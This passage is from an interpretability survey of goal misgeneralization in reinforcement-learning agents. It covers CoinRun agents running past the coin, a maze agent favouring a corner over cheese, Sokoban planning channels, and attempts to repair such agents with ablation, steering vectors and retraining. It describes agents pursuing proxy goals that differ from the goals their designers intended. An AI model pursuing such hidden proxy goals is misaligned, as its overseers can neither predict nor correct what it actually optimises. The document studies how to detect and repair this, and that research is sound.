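Next they made the end wall permeable, so the character could run through it. In all 114 cases in which the character reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the character reached the wall, at about the 35th step, and then fell. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

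The critic and the actor therefore have different proxies. The critic gives its highest estimates at a particular location, beside the end wall, while the actor follows a direction and moves right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", since the actor learned from a critic that had itself learned the wrong thing.

The actor could learn something different from the critic that trained it because "go to the wall" and "go right" earned the same reinforcement in training. Each step to the right brought the character closer to the place the critic valued, so the critic's estimates reinforced moving right throughout the level. The character could not pass the wall, and the episode ended at the coin beside it, so the actor had no training examples of what to do on the far side. It could learn whichever rule was easier. jbkjr and Langosco suggest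 that going right is simpler for an actor because it can be stated in terms of the agent's own moves, without reference to anything in the image.

The test allows another reading, because an agent that aims for the end of the level, and recognises the end by being unable to go further, would also run through a wall that let it pass. But the result does rule out that the actor was trying to be next to the wall, which is the goal that a search for the features that most affect the value estimate would suggest.

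### How much training it takes to repair the goal

The most successful repairs so far have changed the training instead of the network's features. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. A commenter on the earlier post read its graph as showing that 2% cut the failure to about a third. The commenter also noticed that the agents then died or got stuck somewhat more often, and wondered whether they had learned that running right was not enough before learning what to do instead.

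It is a little surprising that 2% is enough. An agent that ignores the coin and always runs to the end loses at most 10 points in each level with a random coin. If 2% of levels have one, it loses at most 0.2 points per level on average, so a training process that stopped within 0.2 of the best possible score could leave the proxy in place. The theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers this situation, but it describes only what training could produce. In CoinRun, the agent evidently kept improving until it gained the last fraction of a point.

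That paper proposes choosing the training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's actual score. An agent that runs to the end has no regret when the coin is there and a regret of 10 when it runs past a coin in the middle. A program that searches for levels with high regret will therefore keep producing levels with moved coins until the agent goes to them. The paper proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum also scores within that margin of the best score under any mixture of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but did not always prevent the failure. They also need a correct reward in the unusual levels and a way to generate those levels.

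Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They averaged results over ten training runs, testing each agent on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level again ran past it when it was elsewhere. But when the coin's position in training varied over only the last 20% of the level, the agents learned to collect it anywhere, including in parts of the level where they had never seen a coin.

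They also made the coin invisible, which is the closest anyone has come to ablating it. The agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward as it did with a visible coin, so it had been collecting coins only by running into them. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline, and their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it. The coin may have attracted that agent slightly, but far too little to make it change course reliably.

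#### Retraining on a guessed reward

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, so the paper only outlines its steps. The agent first trains on ordinary levels. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and constructs two guesses about what the reward was for. One guess corresponded to reaching the right-hand end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

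A person looks at one typical image for each guess and picks the correct guess, which supplies a single bit of information. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps with that guess as its reward. A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximises the average of the two guesses.

The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
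|---|---|
| Script that moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The script collects the coin in more than half of the levels without looking for it. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's lead of 3.63 points may just come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The invisible-coin test is the better control because it compares an agent with itself, so skill stays the same.

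The difference between the agents is clearer in individual levels. In one, the standard agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turns back and takes the coin. The ACE agent still misses the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper does not separate these into deaths, failures to find the coin and any remaining tendency to go right.

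The extra 100,000 steps are 0.05% of the 200 million steps the standard agent trained for. An agent could hardly learn to play CoinRun from scratch in that time, so the retraining must have used existing skills. This fits the idea that the standard agent was able to go to the coin but lacked a reason to. It doesn't show that the original network had a usable coin feature, because retraining can also create or strengthen one.

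#### Whether the old goal survives

An agent retrained to collect coins may keep some of its earlier tendency to go to the end of the level. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for similar leftover preferences in small mazes. They rewarded each agent for reaching an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents on a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They compared 108 agents by offering each one pairs of objects and recording which it reached first.

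Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature less than it would have without the overlap. Reversing the order of the stages could then change the final preferences significantly.

These results come from coloured shapes in mazes, so applying them to CoinRun is a guess. But they suggest that a second round of training should avoid levels where the coin is still mostly on the right, since these would reward the old habit along with the new goal. They also suggest that the two repairs differ, because the agents trained with 2% random coins encountered those coins while learning the game, whereas the ACE agent encountered its new reward after the old behaviour had formed.

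### What deleting the coin or the wall should do

The experiments above support some predictions about ablation, but these remain predictions. Consider the level in which the character stands near the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the actor's preference for going right over going left is

2 + 1 × wall − 0.2 × coin,

where wall and coin are each 1 if the network detects them and 0 if not. The 2 is a constant tendency to move right, and the small last term is the weak pull of the coin. With both in view, the preference is 2.8. Deleting the coin makes it 3, deleting the wall makes it 1.8, and deleting both leaves it at 2. The agent goes right in every case.

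Ablating a feature cannot remove the 2, because the 2 does not depend on the image. If an actor's proxy is a direction, most of that proxy could be stored this way, spread over weights that favour moving right almost regardless of what the network sees. Removing both the constant and the wall feature would give −0.2, and the agent would turn back for the coin, much as the bird classifier falls back on shape. But the agent would then have no preference wherever it sees neither coin nor wall, so it would probably never get far enough to find most coins.

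An actor that pursues the wall itself would respond differently. Its preference might be 3 × wall − 0.2 × coin, which falls from 2.8 to −0.2 when the wall is deleted. The predictions for this situation, with the wall ahead and the coin behind, are as follows.

| Feature deleted | Actor that moves right regardless | Actor that pursues the end wall | Actor that pursues the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goes right | Goes to the wall | Turns back to the coin |
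| Coin | Goes right | Goes to the wall | Stops turning back |
| End wall | Goes right | Loses interest in the wall, and may turn back if the coin has any pull | Turns back to the coin |

The permeable wall is evidence that the first column describes Langosco and colleagues' agent. In ordinary levels, the first two kinds of actor would be hard to tell apart even after an edit. The character sees only its surroundings, so the end wall is out of view for most of the level, and deleting it cannot affect the path there. By the time the wall comes into view, the character is already running towards it.

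The invisible-coin results make the effect of deleting a coin feature easier to predict. Making an object invisible removes every trace of it, whereas the buzzsaw edit removed only part of the network's ability to detect buzzsaws. If making coins invisible hardly changes the reward of an agent that runs past them, deleting one coin feature should change it even less, unless the edit damages something else.

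Such damage is likely. In the network that Hilton and colleagues studied, the direction that detects coins also responds strongly to the speed display when the character runs right at full speed. Deleting it would remove some of the agent's information about its own speed, which it needs for jumping. Deleting wall detection would do more damage, because the character has to climb over walls throughout the level, and a network that can't detect tall walls may get stuck at the first one. An experimenter could check for damage by making the same edit in levels without a coin, or in parts of the level far from the end. If the agent dies more often there too, the edit has affected a skill.

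In Pong, a deletion that looks harmless can remove a skill. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that easily beats the computer-controlled opponent. The opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, and their heights have a correlation of 99.6%. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball, although the ball was still visible. It had apparently been using the paddle as a cue for the ball. Somebody who saw only the score might conclude that the agent no longer had the goal of winning.

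The network may also have no single feature for the end of the level that could be deleted cleanly. It might recognise the end by the wall, by the edge of the level beyond the wall, or by a combination that includes the coin, so deleting the wall alone could leave the other cues in place. Hilton and colleagues proposed that readable features tend to form only for things that vary in training. CoinRun varies the layout of its objects from level to level, and the features they found were for objects. Two researchers judged 4% to 53% of the features interpretable after training on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% after training on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues regarded the hypothesis as highly unproven. If the hypothesis is right, training with the coin always at the end of the level does little to make an agent represent the two separately. Placing the coin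 at random during training would then make the features easier to separate, but it would also correct the goal that the ablation was meant to test.

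## Maze experiments: suppressing the cheese and suppressing the corner

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied is an intermediate case between training with a coin that never moves and training with one that moves everywhere. The cheese moved during training, but only within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The network therefore needed some way to detect the cheese, since reaching that region did not guarantee reaching the right square. But the cheese did not move enough to stop the mouse from heading for the corner in other mazes. Turner, who supervised the project, also looked at a related network trained with the cheese always in the corner square. That mouse never went out of its way for cheese.

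The team tried to suppress both the intended object (the cheese) and the proxy (the corner) in the 5 by 5 network, but succeeded only with the cheese.

### When the mouse goes to the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese lay outside its training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so somebody who predicted "cheese" every time would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, reached 82.4% on held-out mazes using three distances:

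- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was large. Removing the first distance reduced accuracy to 75.9%. Removing either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but those two are closely correlated, so each provides much of the same information. The researchers also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to go to the cheese. They are less sure that the straight-line distance from the decision square independently affects the mouse's behavior.

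A planner that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and subtracts a penalty for each step would not behave like this. Its choices would depend on the number of steps, not on the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. In one maze that Mini and colleagues describe, the mouse made a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the top right. In another, where the cheese was farther from the corner, it would not make a two-square detour. Measured by detours, the cheese would be worth at least four steps in the first maze and less than two in the second.

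Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that the situation determines which one prevails. The cheese attracts the mouse most strongly near the corner, where the mouse earned all its rewards in training. The regression also fits a description without goals, in which the mouse has a learned tendency to approach cheese that is stronger in familiar surroundings.

"The corner" is only an approximate name for the proxy. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner and settles in a dead end well below the top right. The team at first dismissed these runs as exceptions, but later decided that the mouse's goals were more complex than reaching two places. In 2024 another experimenter removed all the inner walls. The mouse then headed for the top right when it was near an edge or another corner, but showed no clear preference in the middle of the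 open space.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked whether the mouse prefers to go up. In a maze without cheese, its probability of moving up was more than 80%, which fits both a preference for "up" and a preference for the corner. They then built a maze in which the path to the corner began with a step left, and the mouse went left with a probability of 96%. This is good evidence against the rule "go up", although it comes from a single maze. They also considered whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese, but when they placed the mouse in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left, its probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was less than 10%. Its most likely move was down, at about 51%.

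### Overwriting the cheese's location

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and examined the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network. They found 11 channels whose positive values follow the cheese's position. Zeroing only one of these, channel 55, slightly but reliably weakened the mouse's attraction to the cheese, and they saw no other effect on the mouse's behaviour.

They then tested all 11 channels by resampling, which replaces the channels' values with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the mouse should behave as though the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and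 in 11% when it was in the same place.

A second measurement gave weaker support. For 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square, then repeated this with 11 channels picked at random from the rest.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
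| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location matters for the first set of channels and not for the second. The changes are small partly because the average includes many squares where a false cheese location makes little difference to the next move. But if the 11 channels carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88% figure should have been close to zero, and it is higher than the corresponding figure for the other channels. The 11 channels may carry some further information, or they may just have more influence on the output, so any disturbance in them matters more. Mini and colleagues give some evidence for the second explanation. Resampling channel 55 with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.18%, compared with 0.06% for a channel they picked at random.

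The researchers next tried to direct the mouse to a location they chose. Channel 55 normally has a value of around 0.6 at the cheese's position. They set a single number in its grid to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This resembles the proposal to retarget a search by rewriting one entry, although it is disputed whether the entry represents a goal or only a belief about where the cheese is.

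To measure how well the edit worked, they used a normalised path probability. If the shortest path to a square has n steps, and the policy gives the right move at each step the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the measure is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 scores about 0.69, the cube root of the product. Taking the root allows a fair comparison between near and distant squares, but the score is a typical probability per step, not a success rate. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to a square 20 steps away only about once in 6,000 attempts.

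In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one number to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside those 11 channels. It holds the information redundantly, like the classifier with two copies of the background.

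The mouse still tended to go to the top right corner despite the edits. The edits raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance from the path to that corner, but squares far from the path remained hard to reach. When the resampled channels placed the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse went to the top right instead in most examples. A team member guessed, without calculating, that such edits would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

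### Subtracting the cheese

The cheese vector is a steering vector that covers the whole layer, so it does not depend on having found the right channels. Writing A for the activations, the vector for a given maze is

c = A(cheese present, mouse at start) − A(cheese absent, mouse at start).

At each later step the researchers replace the activations with

A′ = A(cheese present, mouse at its current square) + α c,

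where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse mostly took the path to the top right instead. It still found its way through the maze, whereas a random vector with entries of similar size made its moves incoherent. So the cheese vector did something more specific than disturb the network.

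Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector had hardly any effect. If it measured a general desire for cheese, as the team first suspected, adding it should have made the mouse keener. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first, though the walls could be completely different. A general desire should be the same wherever the cheese is, so the vector should have worked in any maze.

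Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, proposed that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese in one place. This explains both results. A vector that hides cheese on the left of the picture does not hide cheese on the right, and strengthening the signal does nothing for a mouse that already sees the cheese. To test this, the researchers compared the edited mouse with an unedited mouse in the same maze without cheese. In some mazes the two behaved identically at every square. In a few they did not, so Mini and colleagues call "hides the cheese location" an important approximation but not a full explanation.

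A commenter on the original post gave a simple reason to expect the subtraction to make the network blind to the cheese. The same subtraction on the picture's pixels would just erase the cheese. It should have much the same effect at later layers as long as the network is still mostly decoding the picture, and the layer where it stops working would show where the network starts to plan its moves. On this view, the vector works because the experimenters applied it at an early enough layer.

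The subtraction is the wrong repair because it suppresses the cheese rather than the corner, which is like deleting the bird from the classifier's picture and leaving the background. A planner that values both the cheese and the corner should go to the corner when it cannot see the cheese, so the result does not imply that the mouse has stopped valuing cheese.

The result holds beyond the one network. Before looking at the 14 sister networks, Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the method would visibly work on at least seven. It worked on nearly all of them. The network trained with the cheese always in the corner square had no cheese-seeking to suppress, the 2 by 2 network was ambiguous because it seldom went to the cheese, and the result for the 14 by 14 network was less clean.

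### Adding and subtracting the corner

A true counterpart to the cheese vector would need a maze without a top-right corner, and there is no such maze. Turner used a different comparison, based on an observation by Grietzer: the mouse heads for the top right more strongly when a corridor reaches the extreme top right of the game's grid. In many mazes none does, because the game pads smaller mazes with walls. Turner therefore opened a path to a higher square in such a maze and calculated

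t = A(path open, mouse at start) − A(original maze, mouse at start),

leaving the cheese as it was.

Adding t to the activations in the original maze strengthened the mouse's tendency to go to the corner. In a maze where it had previously settled in a dead end below the top right, the mouse now went all the way up. Adding half the vector had a slight effect, while adding the full vector had a strong one. Multiplying the vector by 5 had little further effect, but multiplying it by 20 made the mouse's behaviour break down. In one very small maze, the vector had no effect.

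The vector also worked in mazes with different walls, although not always cleanly. In one case the mouse seemed to follow an instruction to go up and then right. A vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the centre of a larger one. Padding puts a small maze in the middle of the grid, so its top-right corner can lie near the centre of a large maze. If this explains the result, the vector marks a place in the image, much as the cheese vector does.

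Mini and colleagues found that subtracting t did not weaken the pull of the corner, although it should have. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

| Vector | The two mazes compared | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | With and without cheese | Little or none | The mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | With and without an open path to the extreme top right | The corner pulls more strongly | Little or none |

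The two effective edits can be combined. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese and also draws it more strongly to the corner. Both edits lead it away from what its designers wanted.

### Why subtracting the corner may have failed

The experimenters could suppress the intended object with this method, but not the proxy. The two vectors come from different kinds of comparison, so we can't conclude from this result that proxies are harder to remove in general.

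Suppose that each pull depends on a signal x, and that the rest of the network treats anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. For the cheese signal, x is 1 when cheese is in view. Subtracting 1 removes the signal, while adding 1 has no effect because the network treats 2 as 1. For the corner signal, x is 0 when the maze has no open path to the extreme top right. Adding 1 switches the signal on, while subtracting 1 has no effect because the network treats −1 as 0. The table above would then follow entirely from the choice of test mazes, which contained cheese but lacked the open path.

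This explanation predicts that an artificial cheese signal should attract the mouse when there is no cheese. Edits to channel 55 did attract the mouse in mazes with the cheese removed. The explanation also predicts that subtracting the top-right vector should have an effect in mazes where the path is open. It must have an effect at the starting square, because there the subtraction gives exactly the activations for the same maze with the path closed. But the mouse also heads for the top right when the path is closed, so even a completely successful subtraction would remove only the extra attraction of the open path and leave the original proxy in place.

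A second possibility is that most of the pull toward the corner does not exist as a signal at this layer. The top right is in the same direction in every maze, so training could have built a preference for it into the weights of later layers, like the constant tendency to move right in the CoinRun example. Such a preference would be the same in every maze, so it would cancel out of any vector that represents a difference between two mazes. The maze in which the mouse went left to reach the corner suggests that any such preference is more than a habit of going up, but later layers could combine a fixed destination with information about the walls from earlier layers.

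Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give to the corner and that adding the vector raises this priority. This alone does not explain why subtracting the vector fails, because subtraction should then lower the priority. The explanation also needs something like the floor at 0 in the example above. Another possibility is that the vector has little to do with the usual proxy. A mouse that often stops short of the corner may be following a looser rule, and it may head for the extreme top right mainly because of the edit.

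If the signal was already at its minimum, a better comparison might still suppress the proxy at this layer. If the preference is in the later weights, experimenters would have to edit those weights or the activations nearer the output. Either method is hard to apply to the corner, because a steering vector needs two inputs that differ in the feature. It's easy to draw a maze without cheese, but not one without a corner. Classifiers are easier to repair partly because the background of a bird picture is easy to replace.

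### Zeroing a channel that pushes the mouse up

In July 2023 another experimenter studied the same network's last convolutional layer, which is nearer the output. Only fully connected layers follow it, and each value in those layers can depend on every value in the layer before. The experimenter drew two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the path to the cheese began with a step up in one and a step to the right in the other. The experimenter compared the activations for these mazes, then for rotated versions of them, and found channel 121. Its values added up to around 36 when the path to the cheese led up, and to about 10 or less otherwise.

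In mazes with the cheese in its training region, a sum above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up, and the mouse went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up at about 95% of decision squares where the sum was above 30, but this usually did not lead it to the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moves to the right. When its sum was above 30 and the cheese was in the training region, the cheese was to the right in 98% of cases. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went right just as often, but this led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 65%.

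The last layers respond to channel 121 in the same way in both kinds of maze, but the channel's activity matches the path to the cheese in one kind and the path to the corner in the other. The farther the cheese was from the top right, the less often the channel's activity matched the path to it.

The experimenter then set the whole channel to zero and let the mouse run in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, with the cheese always in the bottom-right corner.

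| | Edited mouse found the cheese | Edited mouse did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original mouse found the cheese | 36.6% | 3.5% |
| Original mouse did not | 15.7% | 42.2% |

The original mouse found the cheese in 40% of the mazes and the edited mouse in 52%. (The published figures add up to 98%, leaving 2% of the mazes unexplained.) Zero was a reasonable replacement value because this channel is often close to 0 in normal use. Of all the maze interventions, this one most resembles repairing a classifier, because the agent reached the intended object more often after a feature was deleted, without further training.

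The choice of mazes makes it hard to tell what the edit removed. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the experimenter chose to put the cheese at the bottom right because the mouse would seldom need to go up to reach it. Suppose channel 121 adds 3 to the preference for going up and everything else adds 2 to the preference for going right. Zeroing the channel makes the mouse go right. This helps if the cheese is at the bottom right, but if the cheese were at the top left and the channel added 3 because it detected the way there, the same edit would send the mouse away from the cheese.

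If the edit had removed the corner as a goal, the mouse should also have stopped seeking the corner when the path there leads right. There is no reason to expect this, since channel 73 still pushes it right. The result fits better with the edit having removed a response that happened to be harmful in these mazes. The mouse may even reach some of the extra cheese by accident, just as the script that only moves and jumps right collects more than half of the CoinRun coins. A mouse less inclined to go up will more often end up along the bottom of the maze, whether or not it is pursuing cheese. Repeating the edit with the cheese at the top left would help settle this, as would removing the cheese and counting how often the edited mouse still reaches the bottom-right corner.

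Channel 121 also fails to meet one condition for repairing a classifier by ablation, that the unwanted feature can be separated from the wanted one. It leads the mouse to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner and to the corner otherwise, so zeroing it removes both contributions. The network's middle layer has channels that follow only the cheese, but near the output the two destinations have merged into directions of movement.

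The network also holds these directions in many places. The experimenter zeroed 16 channels that had seemed important in the original pair of mazes. This changed the mouse's preferences considerably, but it would still have gone to the cheese in the maze shown. Zeroing is a cruder test for some of these channels, such as channel 7 in this layer, which normally varies between about 20 and 55, far from 0.

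### Other maze agents

The experimenter guessed that the proxy arose because the network first learned to go to the top right and only later to look for the cheese, and training ended before the first tendency disappeared. This would resemble the leftover preferences of Brown and Young's agents, except that the maze mouse had the same task throughout.

Those agents also had more orderly preferences than the mouse's changing detours might suggest. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B as

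1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which of the two objects an agent would reach first more often. The researchers ran 100 episodes in different mazes for each pair, so the effects of distance would tend to average out. An agent can therefore have a stable ranking of objects and still choose differently from maze to maze, as the mouse did.

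*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also used the maze again in 2025, in a new version of the game where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. It addresses the failure by changing the training levels, so it does not test whether the new agents have a counterpart to the cheese vector or channel 121.

Another network may not have the same channels or even learn the same proxies. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze and tested in over 10 million episodes. When one object had the goal's colour and another had its shape, the agents' choice depended on which colour channel of the image they had learned to use for detecting the goal. The channel they learned to use was arbitrary, and repeating the same training with a different random seed could reverse the preference. This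 is less of a concern for the cheese vector, because Turner also checked it on the sister networks, but the result for channel 121 comes from a single trained network.

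## Agents with readable plans or several targets

Nobody has shown that the CoinRun and maze agents compare possible futures before they move. If they only follow trained responses, an ablation might fail to change their target because the network doesn't represent one. A better test is possible with agents that build plans researchers can read from the network's activations, and with agents that have to choose among several objects or tasks.

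### Sokoban: a network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the internals of a network that plays the game well. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one pass to the next. It learned by ordinary actor-critic training, with no planning built in.

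The network has three layers of 32 channels and runs through them three times before each move. Of the 96 channels, 59 are *path channels*. A strong activation in a path channel on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in the channel's direction. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, the "down" channels are active on the first two squares of its path and the "right" channels on the next two. Some channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can represent two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

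Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and the marked square is square 5. The weights that process the image start a path at both ends by activating "right" on squares 1 and 4. The weights between the path channels then extend the path one square at a time, forwards from square 1 to square 2 and backwards from square 4 to square 3. The two halves now meet, which completes the plan. The weights that let a path turn are weaker, so it mostly turns when it cannot go straight.

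If square 3 is a wall, the network gives it a negative value, and the same weights carry that value back along the path to squares 2 and 1. This erases the plan to go right, so a path that starts downward can replace it. When two directions are active for the same square, they suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

The weights between path channels encode where each move leads, so they form part of a model of what actions do. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a real example of the learned planner that Hubinger and colleagues had described as possible, and they found the same kind of structure in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

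### Edits that change the route

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels matter by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier passes and letting the network recompute their values. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. An agent that forgets its plans will fail more levels whatever its target is, so this experiment shows where the plans are stored without showing which target they serve.

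They also edited channels to change the agent's next move, testing this on 10,000 moves. The edits worked 86.3% of the time in the channels for box movements and 53.2% in those for the player's movements. The player channels have no influence while the player is pushing a box. In the channels that hold only the next move, the edits worked at least 98.9% of the time. Edits based on linear classifiers worked less well, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. The classifiers had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a tool for finding features can rely on spurious cues too.

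In another test, changing the negative values at walls to positive made the network plan a path straight through a wall. The edit damaged the agent's model of what actions do, but the planned path still led to a marked square. In a larger sample, the edit protected the neighbouring part of the plan from erasure in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, redirected a similar network over whole levels. They trained linear classifiers to read two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either answer could also be "never". Each classifier has a vector w for each possible answer, and the researchers replaced the activations g at a square with

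g′ = g + w,

which pushes the network towards representing that answer there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which one box could reach a marked square by a short or a long route. The unedited agent took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted a trial as a success only when the agent solved the level by the long route.

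| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same edit with random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes diverted the agent as well, but their success varied widely from one vector to the next.

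In every successful run, all the boxes still ended up on marked squares. The agent reached the same outcome by a worse route, so the edit changed its plan but not its target.

Bush and colleagues also used such edits to improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, one box is next to a marked square at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box is at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the square blocks the corridor. The agent failed all of these levels unless it had extra time to plan. When the researchers added a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, the agent solved levels it had failed before. The edit added a missing step to the agent's plan without changing its goal.

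The plan also includes which marked square each box will go to. The network sometimes assigns a box to one marked square and then switches to another as it continues planning. An edit that sent a box to a different marked square would therefore change only how the network pursues its goal.

The agent also passes a version of the test that James applied to Romeo and the iron filings. In five example levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the planned route after the first move, and the agent found another way each time. When they instead removed a wall to open up a shorter route, the agent ignored the shorter route in two of five examples.

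### Where an edit to Sokoban's target would have to go

The researchers in both studies did not try to make the agent pursue any goal other than putting boxes on marked squares, and none of their interventions did. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that identifying a network's goal directly will eventually let researchers correct goal misgeneralization.

Eight of the network's channels mainly show where the marked squares are. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same network, found that a single channel can distinguish the squares that still need a box from those that already have one. Taufeeque and colleagues note informally that ablating one of the eight channels changed the agent's behaviour on 18 of 20 levels, but they do not describe how.

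Writing a false marked square into such a channel might make the agent push a box onto bare floor. As with the maze agent's cheese channels, the push could simply result from a false belief about where the marked squares are. Giving the agent a new target would mean changing which kind of object starts a backward path, which depends on the weights that process the image. Comparing levels would not reveal those weights, just as it would not reveal a fixed preference for the corner in the maze agent.

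One experiment shows how the network ranks its plans. The agent loses 0.1 reward with each step, so a shorter route is normally better. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's starting activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing, the network chose the shorter one.

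The network apparently favours whichever route connects first. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter one, because paths grow one square at a time. Connecting first is a proxy for shortness inside the planner, but it is not a proxy goal, because both routes take the box to the same place.

An agent can also behave oddly for reasons other than an odd target. In one training level in the 2024 study, the network repeatedly puts a box on a marked square, removes it and puts a different box there. Each placement adds 1 to the reward and each removal subtracts 1, so the agent gains nothing. The network may just have assigned two boxes to the same square, although placing boxes seems to have become an end in itself.

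### Heist: suppressing a place

In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent collects up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. An experimenter at the University of Cape Town trained a small network on Heist for about 800 million steps, then placed the three keys and the gem in four corridors without locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem but took the blue key first in 93% of trials. As with the agent that collected more keys than it could use, this could be a learned goal or a trained response to the sight of a key, because whenever a training level contained a blue key, that key was the next thing to fetch.

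The experimenter then added the same number to every activation in one of the later convolutional layers. Adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. The agent could still navigate, but it more often collected nothing with the largest shifts. Steering vectors like those used on the maze agent gave much less control.

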